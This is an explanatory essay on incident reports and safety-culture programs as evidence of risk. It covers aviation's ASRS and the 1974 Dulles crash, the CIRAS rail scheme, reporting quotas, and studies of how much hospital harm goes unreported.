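# Incident reporting and safety-culture programs as evidence about risk in complex and automated systems

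## What are incident reports and safety-culture programs, and what evidence do they offer?

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, in the running of an aircraft, a reactor, a hospital ward or some other hazardous system, usually written by someone who took part in the event or saw it happen. A safety-culture program is an organisation's effort to assess and improve how its people treat safety in practice, through staff surveys, training and rules on how managers respond to mistakes. Airlines, railways, nuclear operators and hospitals collect incident reports and run safety-culture programs, and developers of AI systems have begun to publish incident reports of their own. These organisations use the results partly as evidence, to judge how likely a serious accident is before one happens.

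Counting accidents is no longer a good way to measure risk in aviation, because major crashes have become so rare. AOPA, the American pilots' association, notes that the United States once had an air disaster every year or so and recently went 15 years without a major crash. If major crashes happen independently at an average rate of one every 15 years, there is a 72 percent chance of no crash in any given five years. If that rate doubled, the chance would still be 51 percent.

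Accidents are rare, and they are also hard to learn from. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, pointed out that pilots often die in the accidents they could best explain, and that survivors who admit an error may face ruinous lawsuits. Less serious events happen far more often, the people involved survive to describe them, and lawsuits seldom follow.

### The terms, in one example

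Two flights into Dulles Airport, near Washington, illustrate nearly all of the field's terms. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes both in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975). On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for an approach to runway 12 while the aircraft was still 44 miles out. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the runway. The ground ahead rose almost that high. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountainside 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, which NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies as United, had made the same descent for the same reason and landed safely.

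An incident is, broadly, any unwanted event in a system's operation, though laws and agencies often define it more narrowly. The United descent was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a barrier held or by luck. A barrier is anything that stops a failure from growing into an accident, whether a device, a procedure, an alarm or a person. The Dulles approach had several. The chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch before the final approach. The TWA captain noticed the figure and discussed it with his crew, but decided that the clearance still let him go lower. A warning horn sounded when the aircraft came within 500 feet of the ground, only seven seconds before impact. The most effective barrier that day was a question from another pilot, who had been cleared for the same approach from far out. That pilot asked the controller for the minimum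 safe altitude, got it, and landed without trouble.

A latent condition is a weakness in design, training or management that lies unnoticed until it combines with other failures. The latent condition at Dulles was the phrase "cleared for the approach", which left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what. The US Air Force and TWA itself had noticed the problem and warned the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots could misread the phrase. Such a warning is a hazard report, which describes a dangerous condition before it has led to any event.

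Engineers also use the term "precursor" for an event or condition that completes part of a known path to an accident. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, treat a near miss as a precursor that stops just short of an accident. They admit that distinguishing near misses from other precursors is partly a matter of judgement.

### Reason's barrier model

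The usual argument for learning about crashes from flights that landed safely comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who in *Human error* (Reason, 2000) likened a system's barriers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers, managers and writers of procedures create and which may lie dormant for years. An organisation can find and fix a latent condition, such as a misleading procedure, before it contributes to an accident, but nobody can foresee the exact slip a pilot will make.

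Near misses look so attractive in this model because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose a hazard must get past three barriers, and each fails independently once in a hundred times. All three fail together once in a million times, while the first two fail and the third holds 99 times in a million. Anyone who collects those near misses therefore has 99 cases of barrier failure to study for every accident.

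This result depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose instead that every failure stems from one latent condition, which is present on 2 percent of occasions and gives each barrier a 50 percent chance of failing. Each barrier still fails once in a hundred times, but all three fail together 2,500 times in a million, and near misses at the last barrier are no more common than accidents. Dulles looks more like this case, since one ambiguous phrase weakened both the pilots' and the controller's checks on the altitude.

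*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the history of Reason's Swiss cheese model and collects the criticisms of it. The engineer Nancy Leveson objected that the model assumes that layers of defence fail independently. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, objected that it puts causes in a straight line, when in complex systems causes and effects act on each other. Other critics complained that it gives investigators no method for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole. Larouzee and Le Coze still defend the model as a shared image that helped turn attention from the individual to the organisation. Reason himself conceded that no experiment could refute it. The model therefore gives a good reason to study near misses, but only data can settle whether near misses predict accidents, as Heinrich supposed in his well-known triangle of minor and major injuries.

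### The life of a report

A near miss becomes evidence only if several people act on it in turn, and some of the information can be lost at each step.

Before an incident can be reported, someone must notice it, recognise it as worth reporting and not just a private embarrassment, and file a report. The United captain believed that his clearance allowed the descent, and the crew found the error only because they went back over the approach after landing. They reported it through an internal program that United had started that January, which offered anonymity and promised no punishment. People elsewhere had less reason to report. Witnesses told the National Transportation Safety Board that fear of punishment had kept reports of unsafe conditions from reaching the airlines and the FAA.

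Once a report arrives, an analyst decides how much attention it deserves and codes it by sorting it into standard categories so that others can find it. Details that the categories leave out become hard to search for. Then someone investigates. United asked several of its pilots to read the Dulles chart, and all of them read it correctly. The airline concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and no procedure to change. It largely discounted the warning for a weak reason, since a few correct readings did not change the fact that one crew had misread the chart in flight.

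The last step is to make a change. United sent a reminder to its pilots and spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower. Its representative believed after the discussion that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 nautical miles and normally watch the flights on radar. But TWA 514 got its clearance at 44 miles, and its crew had not been sent United's reminder.

Even when a change follows, it may fail to address the cause. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* cites a pilot who landed with the wheels up because his noise-cancelling headset had drowned out the warning horn. He recommended that pilots uncover one ear for landing, which would not have changed the headset's design. A contributor to the British reporting system also condemned much the same habit, because crews with one ear uncovered mishear each other.

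### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA responded to the crash in May 1975, before the investigators had finished, by opening a national reporting program that offered its users a limited waiver of punishment. According to Reynard, pilots and others soon had misgivings about confessing to the agency that could discipline them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating on 15 April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the system's four design principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

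The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular with the current rules, explains how confidentiality works. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst can telephone the reporter to clear up a point before NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. Analysts also delete the names of people and companies, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. This protects the reporter, but a researcher who finds a puzzling report ten years later cannot ask the reporter about it.

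Reynard separated two kinds of legal protection. Use immunity bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement. Transactional immunity spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA grants the latter on four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
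- the person filed the report within ten days.

Reynard thought a reporting system might survive without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. Neither type of immunity covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities without removing the names.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days and assign it a broad category. Only the reports they select are fully coded and added to the public database, and multiple reports of the same event are combined into one record. If a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the mismatch and set a date for correcting it. NASA cannot order a correction itself,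 and Reynard noted that its analysts may not check a reporter's account with other people.

Monthly intake has grown from about 400 reports in the early days to 8,846 in February 2026, when NASA issued 36 alerts. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on the paperwork involved, NASA estimated that it would receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines from their own programs. An increase in the total can therefore result from a new data link rather than more safety problems in flight.

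Some reporting is also mandatory, and a report to NASA does not replace one that other rules require. In a mandatory scheme, a law or regulator lists the events that operators must disclose. Gnoni and Saleh give the example of the European Union, whose member states must report near misses at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. A fixed list makes the resulting count easier to interpret, at least if operators comply, but it can include only the kinds of event its writers thought of. Reynard argued that compulsion produces more reports but shallower ones, while volunteers tend to explain why an event happened. He ran a voluntary system, so he was not neutral, but his reasoning is plausible.

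### Safety culture

Whether people report depends a good deal on how their organisation treats those who speak up. That treatment is part of its safety culture, the shared values and habits that shape how it handles safety in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency traces the term to a 1986 report in which its nuclear safety advisory group reviewed the Chernobyl reactor accident. The group developed the idea further in 1988. Reason argued that the complete absence of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the accident. In his account, people report only where they trust the organisation, and trust requires a just culture, meaning a policy that protects those who report honest mistakes but not reckless or deliberate acts.

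In *What is safety culture?*, RSSB, the British rail safety body, acknowledges that the term has no universal definition and lists definitions ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". Programs that quantify safety culture usually measure safety climate instead, which is employees' perceptions of safety at a given time, as measured by a survey. Surveys provide different evidence from incident reports. A 1974 survey asking American pilots whether they feared punishment for reporting might well have exposed the silence that witnesses later described, but the answers would have contained nothing about the Dulles chart.

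### Three uses of reports

Organisations use incident reports to find hazards that nobody in charge knew about, to explain why things go wrong, and to measure how large a risk is. The data must meet very different requirements for each use.

One accurate report is enough to identify a hazard. A single crew's misreading of the Dulles approach justified fixing the procedure, regardless of how many other crews had made the same mistake or had not reported it.

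First-hand narratives help explain causes because they describe in detail what people saw, believed and expected, but they can be wrong. The FAA warns in its guidance on the ASRS database that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Also, nobody files a report on an ordinary flight. Reynard found human error in more than 70 percent of ASRS reports, but that figure can't show how dangerous the errors are without data on how often crews make the same errors without incident.

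Measurement is the most demanding use. The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × event rate × capture rate

The number of reports depends on exposure (the amount of activity, such as the number of flights), the event rate (how often the event happens per flight), and the capture rate (the share of those events that get reported). If reports of misread clearances rise from 50 to 100 in a year, pilots may be flying twice as much, misreading clearances twice as often, or reporting twice as large a share of their mistakes. A good safety-culture program should raise the capture rate, so the number of reports can rise even as flying gets safer. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS reports to establish trends or distributions, but recommends them for spotting hazards. Even if the true rate of near misses were known, estimating the accident rate would also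 require an estimate of how often the last barrier fails.

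## Why do people report problems, and why do they stay silent?

The capture rate depends on whether people who see something go wrong report it. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by Denmark's aviation regulator, lists the conditions for a pilot or controller to file a report. They must recognise the event as worth reporting, see some value in reporting it and not fear the consequences too much. They must also know that the reporting system exists and find it easy to use. Every condition is necessary, so a pilot who expects to lose his licence won't report, even if the form is simple.

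*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) cites a survey of 128 British Rail train drivers. Their main reasons for not reporting incidents were that nothing came of reports and that they did not trust their managers, so fear is not always the biggest obstacle. Loyalty to colleagues probably mattered too, since only 3 percent of drivers would have reported a colleague for breaking a rule.

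Bhattacharya (2019), in *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting*, adds paperwork, embarrassment and legal liability to the reasons people stay silent. He also cites research on ships' crews, who reported technical breakdowns and mistakes they had corrected themselves, but not events that might look like professional failures. Those reports alone would overstate the share of problems caused by equipment.

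People can also file a report but leave out important information. In 1995 a consultant reviewed how ScotRail, a Scottish train operator, investigated trains that had passed red signals. Drivers admitted that they would probably give different accounts if nobody could be blamed.

### Protections and their costs

The simplest protection is anonymity. A name the reporter never gave cannot leak, but analysts cannot contact the reporter for details missing from the report. Wright also expects anonymous systems to attract nonsense and attempts to settle scores, though she offers no figures. She prefers confidential reporting of the kind NASA runs, which lets an analyst interview the reporter but not check the account with witnesses or ask the company for technical evidence.

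Immunity from penalties gives people a selfish reason to report. Wright objects that it also distorts the numbers, because several people involved in one event may each file a report to protect themselves, as happened in the early days of the American ASRS. ASRS analysts merge such reports, so her objection applies more to the raw totals than to the database.

In a just culture, managers must decide which acts deserve punishment. James Reason argued for this approach in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), because he thought a "no-blame" policy ignored people who wilfully and repeatedly take dangerous risks. He wrote that in organisations that had tried to separate culpable acts from blameless ones, only around 10 percent of the actions behind bad events turned out to be culpable, so staff could report the rest without fear.

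Before people report an error, they must guess whether they could be punished for it. New Zealand's regulator tried to reserve punishment for recklessness, but the country's aviation law also made carelessness an offence, and the regulator believed that this was why many people hesitated to report. Alaska Airlines promised its staff that it would generally not discipline them for errors they reported, except for a "series of errors" that showed a general lack of care. It defined a series as more than one error, so an employee who had already reported one had a good reason not to report another.

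Wright doubts that a company can go straight from a blame culture to a just culture. Managers can judge people's motives fairly only if staff talk about them openly, and staff won't do that until they trust their managers. She recommends starting with a confidential scheme run by outsiders.

### How CIRAS works

ScotRail launched such a scheme, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS), in September 1996, and the University of Strathclyde ran it. Wright helped to build CIRAS, so she is not a neutral judge of its merits, but her detailed account of the design gives a good idea of how much work it takes to make confidentiality believable.

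To report to CIRAS, a driver sends in a form or telephones, and must give a name. CIRAS staff then ask for an interview, which they hold at the driver's home, in a quiet place or by telephone outside working hours. They never hold it at work, where colleagues might notice and the driver would have to ask for time off. Afterwards they return the form and keep no copy. In the early years they entered the report, without names or locations, on a computer with no network connection, and locked its hard drive in a safe overnight.

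A committee of managers, union representatives and railway inspectors discussed the reports and recommended action. Every three months CIRAS posted a journal to drivers' homes, with a selection of reports, the managers' responses and a blank form. The journal was a direct answer to drivers who thought reporting achieved nothing.

Reporting an incident to CIRAS does not give a driver immunity. Managers can still discipline the driver if they learn of the incident in some other way. But they never learn who reported, so they cannot use the report against the driver. One driver told CIRAS that he had briefly fallen asleep at 60 miles per hour until the bell of the cab's warning system woke him, which he probably would not have told his manager.

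In June 2000 the rail industry's safety directorate made CIRAS compulsory for companies across the network, which expanded it from about 5,000 staff to more than 70,000. Some drivers who had at first distrusted the scheme resented the change because they had come to regard it as their own.

### Edmondson's hospital study

If openness affects reporting, the best-run workplaces may have the worst-looking records. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson came across this possibility by accident in a 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She had expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors.

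Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. They then calculated how many errors per thousand patient-days had harmed a patient or could have. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about how their units worked, and 159 replied.

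The error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7, and units that rated their nurse managers more highly tended to have higher rates. The rank correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

Edmondson thought that units with good managers recorded more errors because staff hid fewer of them, not because they made more. If so, leadership should matter most for errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them. For those errors the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that the investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates,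 with one unit out of place. Unpreventable harm from drugs had no link with leadership, which is some evidence that the better-led units did not simply have sicker patients.

This is suggestive, but with only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not significant by the paper's own standard. Edmondson conceded that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected, and that her data could not show whether open units were safer. Still, a hospital director who ranked these units by recorded errors would have run a big risk of punishing the most honest ones.

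In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson said that such differences arise between units of the same hospital and depend a lot on individual doctors and nurse managers. A nurse in one of the stricter units recalled, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." A hospital-wide reporting policy would not have helped her much. A later survey of more than 650 nurses and nurse managers, described in PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023), also linked speaking up to leaders who include their staff.

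### When the protection changes

Edmondson's units differed in many ways besides openness. A change in the law allows a better comparison, because mostly the same people work under the old and new rules.

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information act forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. According to Christensen, the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as it had in 1996.

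In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that made flight safety reports confidential and protected reporters from punishment. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, reporters have 72 hours to file, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Employers may still retrain reporters or take them off duty for safety reasons. Breaching confidentiality is an offence, and so is failing to report. The law therefore puts some pressure on a controller to report a mistake that a pilot has noticed, because if the pilot reports it, the controller is protected only by reporting it too.

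Flight reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which puts the total for 2002, including reports from air traffic control and airports, at 3,617. The Global Aviation Information Network says air traffic control reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year, but that comparison is misleading because many of the 980 concerned kinds of event that controllers had not reported before. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

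Even this threefold rise can't be credited to protection alone, because the same law made failing to report punishable. The air traffic control company also briefed its controllers at length, set up a new investigation department and began telling people what had come of their reports. The fall after 1997 is easier to interpret, since the main change was that outsiders could now read the reports. The later rise in flight reports may have been only a partial recovery from that fall. If they were still at their 1998 level when the law took effect, a 75 percent increase would have brought them to just under 90 percent of their 1996 level.

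The American evidence is weaker. Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which the airline, the union and the FAA jointly review employees' reports and normally respond with training or fixes instead of penalties. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) explains that all three had to agree to renew each program every two years. Delta's program for pilots ended in 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. Unions and airlines had disagreed about when an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake, and about what counted as a penalty. According to the pilots' union, as cited in the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), many pilots regarded extra simulator training as punishment.

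Delta agreed to restore its program in January 2009, and American followed in March. A closed program receives no reports, so comparing counts from before and after the lapse would not show how pilots respond to weaker protection. The lapses do suggest that pilots' unions would rather have no program than one they distrust.

### Quotas and bonuses

Some companies require reports or pay for them. Bhattacharya studied a shipping company with more than 50 vessels. Each ship had to report at least 30 hazards and two or three near misses a month. In 2017 the company raised the hazard quota to 40 and added a bonus for the ship that reported the most.

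The average ship reported 222 hazards in 2015, 518 in 2016 and 971 in 2017. The quota for near-miss reports stayed at two or three a month, and those reports rose only from 28 to 32 per ship per year. Crews seem to have supplied roughly the number of reports the company asked for.

The extra reports were a poor guide to danger. The number of hazards a ship reported did not correlate significantly with its number of incidents in any of the three years. On one ship, a deck cadet with possibly only a few months at sea wrote all of the deck department's nearly 40 hazard reports for one month. Bhattacharya also cites a study of other mandatory databases, which contained complaints about coffee spills and a lack of beef on Wednesdays alongside reports of blocked emergency exits. Incidents fell from 5.6 per ship in 2015 to 3.6 in 2017, but the company also replaced eight older ships with five newer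 ones during that time. With so few ships and incidents, a modest benefit from the quotas would have been hard to detect.

Incentives can improve reporting as well as spoil it. Wright retells the story of health visitors who earned bonuses when there was no smallpox in their districts, and who consistently earned them while the disease remained endemic. When their managers began paying them for finding cases instead, hidden cases came to light. Wright treats the story as a warning against rewards, but the second reward improved reporting. It may have worked because a doctor can check whether a patient has smallpox, whereas nobody can easily tell whether a sailor reported a hazard because it worried him or because he had a quota to fill.

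### The case against protection

In January 2006 a mechanic died at El Paso, Texas, while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours the pilots asked their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to accept the accident, and the review committee did so before the FAA knew the cause. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline.

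The Inspector General objected that federal agencies investigate accidents anyway, so the program had nothing to gain from accepting this one. The audit also found that some review committees saw ASAP as an amnesty and thought any corrective action inappropriate. Confidentiality rules prevented the auditors from finding out how many other accidents airlines had accepted into their programs.

Secrecy can also keep facts from victims. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people aboard. In the lawsuits that followed, a federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, reasoning that Congress could have made them confidential but never had. The families of people killed in a crash have good reason to want to know whether the airline's pilots had warned it of the danger.

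Supporters of protecting reports from courts reply that people will otherwise stop filing them. AeroSafety World cites an estimate by the Flight Safety Foundation and others that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. That figure looks like an advocate's guess. In Denmark, disclosure cut reports by half, although disclosure is a milder threat than prosecution.

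The reply is convincing for a near miss that only the crew knew about, since a court that can't see the report is no worse off than if the crew had kept quiet. It fails for El Paso, where everyone knew a man had died. The ASRS and the Danish law both exclude accidents from protection, which deals with the El Paso problem but not the Lexington one. Families who want to prove that an airline ignored earlier warnings need the near-miss reports, and pilots may have written those only because someone promised them confidentiality.

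## How much of what goes wrong gets reported?

The capture rate is itself a product of three chances, one for each step that leads to a report:

reports = events × chance of notice × chance of recognition × chance of filing

A near miss gets reported only if staff notice it, recognise it as reportable, and file a report. Suppose they notice half of all near misses, recognise 40 percent of those as reportable, and file reports on half of the ones they recognise. They then report 10 percent of all near misses. If managers removed all fear of punishment and staff reported every near miss they recognised, that share would rise only to 20 percent.

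A change in the share of incidents that staff report can hide a change in safety or make it appear to go the other way. Suppose an airline has 1,000 near misses in a year and its staff report 10 percent of them, which gives 100 reports. The next year it has 600 near misses, but staff report 25 percent, which gives 150 reports. A manager who saw only the reports would think that safety was getting worse, although near misses had fallen by 40 percent.

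Finding out what share of events gets reported requires a count that doesn't rely on reports. Hospitals are a good place to make one, because a patient's medical record usually shows signs of an injury even if nobody reported it.

### The 2025 study of American hospitals

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) based its July 2025 study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, on medical records. The study started with harm that reviewers had already found for HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). For that earlier report, the inspector general had drawn a random sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly serves people aged 65 and over.

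Nurses searched the records of the patients' 834 admissions for signs of possible harm, such as a fall or a test showing low blood sugar. A second reviewer rechecked the records in which the nurses had found nothing. Physicians then read 393 records in full, including 244 flagged in the first stage and 149 others whose patients had returned to hospital within 30 days. The physicians identified 299 harm events and judged 43 percent of them preventable. A quarter of the patients had suffered at least one harm event.

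The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each event. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals replied in 2023, covering 266 of the events. They had captured 94 events, or 35 percent, and missed 49 percent. The inspector general could not tell whether the hospitals had captured the other 16 percent, so the share they missed was between 49 and 65 percent.

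TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons hospitals gave for the events they missed:

- staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because it was a known complication or side effect (46 percent);
- staff could not distinguish it from the patient's underlying disease (20 percent);
- recording such events was not standard practice at the hospital (16 percent, though Fierce Healthcare gives 18);
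- the hospital's systems should have captured the event but did not (8 percent);
- the lapse occurred because the event came after discharge (4 percent).

*Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (Lean Blog, 2026) explains that some hospitals tracked only deaths, serious injuries or events on an official list. Most of the unreported events were therefore missed because hospitals did not recognize them as events to report, and better protection for reporters would not have gotten many of them reported. Fear of punishment is not among the reasons hospitals gave, but they were unlikely to mention it to a federal inspector asking about events five years earlier.

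Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, and they were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Teaching hospitals missed more than other hospitals did.

Hospitals often captured an event without investigating it or making changes. The inspector general had enough information to determine what followed 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring.

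Legal duties to report did not help much either. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and hospitals reported five. Two of the ten unreported events had contributed to deaths, and in one of those two the patient had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. Because the hospitals' own systems had captured all 94 events, the share of all reportable harm that reached the authorities was presumably even lower. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* also lists a September 2025 audit in which nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization.

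### Have hospitals improved since 2012?

The inspector general had run a similar study of patients discharged in October 2008. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reported that hospitals had captured only 40 of 293 harm events, missing 86 percent. That figure is not directly comparable with the later 49 percent, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement.

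The earlier study had no "unclear" category, so every event counted as either captured or missed. The share of events that hospitals confirmed they had captured is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 14 to 35 percent.

The two studies also covered different systems. The 2012 study counted incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs, which supplied 11 of the 40 captured events. The 2025 study added "other surveillance systems". Medical record reviews flagged 54 percent of its captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 percent. In 2012, many hospital administrators described record review as a separate method used alongside incident reports. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from counting more systems, and the published figures do not show that staff had become more willing to report.

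The inspector general also changed the definition of harm between the two samples, counting a wider range of harm from omitted care and setting new thresholds for conditions such as low blood pressure during surgery. Medicare patients also had more chronic disease by 2018, which can make harm harder to distinguish from illness. However, hospitals in the later study had to trace events from about five years earlier, rather than two, so they may have lost evidence of events they had captured.

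HHS OIG is cautious about the trend, saying in its 2025 memo that the figures suggest improvement and on its overview page only that hospitals "may have improved". Hospitals probably capture more harm than they used to, but these studies don't show how much more. They may also follow up less of it, since they investigated 28 of the 40 captured events in the first study and 17 of 48 in the second.

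The 2012 study is more useful for its breakdown by type of event. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections, and only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. A hospital that set its priorities by counting reports would have spent too much on falls and too little on catheters. Administrators worried about this distortion because a fall happens at one moment in plain view, while a blood clot develops slowly and is easy to miss.

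### The Dutch record review and its limits

Nurses and physicians reviewed 5,375 patient records from 2004 at 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries from care that led to disability, death or a longer stay. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) looked for each event in staff incident reports and in patients' informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims.

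Only 18 of the 498 adverse events in the records, or 3.6 percent, appeared in the four reporting systems. Staff had reported ten and patients or their relatives nine, with one event reported by both groups. The systems held 9,432 usable reports for the year, but most concerned patients outside the sample, and most of the rest were about something other than these adverse events.

Nurses wrote most of the staff reports, but many adverse events arose from doctors' decisions. Doctors often discussed complications in their own meetings and did not regard them as reportable incidents. The events that staff reported were, on average, more preventable than those that patients reported. The events patients reported tended to be more severe, though that difference could easily have been due to chance.

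The true capture rate was probably somewhat higher than 3.6 percent, because the researchers could not match anonymous reports and missed complaints that patients made after 2004. The figure also does not describe ordinary admissions, since the original review deliberately sampled many deaths and nearly half of the records belonged to patients who had died in hospital. Even so, no plausible correction would make the reports a good count of adverse events.

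Both the Dutch and the American figures depend on what the reviewers counted as harm. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* argues that most of what the American inspector general labels "harm" is an expected side effect of proper treatment. Its example is a stroke patient who could not swallow, received a feeding tube and developed pneumonia. If the hospital was right not to count this as harm, it did not miss a case.

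This objection has some force, since the physicians judged more than half of the events not preventable. But it does not explain why hospitals captured severe harm no more often than temporary harm, or why they failed to report deaths that the rules covered. A hospital also needs to count expected complications to know whether they are becoming more common.

Record reviewers do not agree well enough to provide a fixed standard. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, combined 54 studies in which reviewers had searched records for clues to harm, as the American nurses did. They found an average of 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but calculated that the rate in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 5 to 165. This range reflects both real differences between hospitals and patients and differences in method. We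 therefore can't tell from the capture rates, 3.6 percent in the Dutch study and 14 percent in the American one, which country's hospitals reported better. Capture rates are most useful for comparing hospitals or years when the same reviewers apply the same definition throughout.

### Why aviation reports are not rates

Aviation has no counterpart to the medical record that covers everything a pilot might report. Flight recorders automatically capture some kinds of event, but not a pilot's confusion over a clearance. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that ASRS data are demonstrably not statistically valid, although people commonly treat them as if they were. Without a fuller record, researchers are tempted to treat the reports as a sample of what goes wrong in the air.

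The first problem is that people choose whether to report. The limited immunity that comes with a report is most useful to a pilot who has broken a rule and thinks someone else noticed. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude on a controller's radar has a strong reason to file, but one who only felt too tired to fly well has little to gain. Altitude deviations may therefore dominate the reports even if fatigue is more common.

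Analysts then choose which reports to enter in the database. According to the FAA, less than 20 percent of submitted reports are entered. Suppose pilots submit 900 reports of routine altitude deviations and 100 of runway confusion. Analysts find the runway reports more interesting, so they enter 60 percent of them and 10 percent of the altitude reports. The database then contains 90 altitude reports and 60 runway reports, so runway confusion makes up 40 percent of the database but only 10 percent of the reports pilots submitted.

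The database also contains no measure of exposure. Total national traffic is a poor substitute if some groups of pilots report much more than others.

FAA specialists have argued that data from some airlines and parts of the industry adequately reflect risk across the whole system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disagreed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, GAO pointed out that not all airlines and aviation workers take part in the FAA's voluntary programs and called for wider data collection. The FAA specialists' argument would hold if participants resembled non-participants, but an airline that runs a good reporting program may well be safer in other ways too.

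Reports can still reveal hazards that a regulator would not otherwise learn of. In the Dutch hospitals, staff reported ten adverse events, nine of which appeared in no complaint or claim from a patient. But even a large number of such events would show only that reports are useful, not how many other events went unreported.

### NASA's attempt to measure rates

NASA tried to solve the problem of self-selection with a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Its researchers would choose pilots at random and ask them about unsafe events they had experienced, rather than wait for reports. Pilots with nothing to report would then be as likely to be included as pilots with many events. If the pilots also said how much they had flown, the researchers could divide events by flying time to get a rate.

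According to GAO's *Aviation Safety*, the researchers prepared carefully, consulting people across the industry, running memory experiments to improve the questionnaire and holding a large field trial. They planned to interview several kinds of aviation worker but surveyed only airline pilots and, in a smaller survey, general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. The project effectively ended when NASA passed a web version of the airline survey to the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union.

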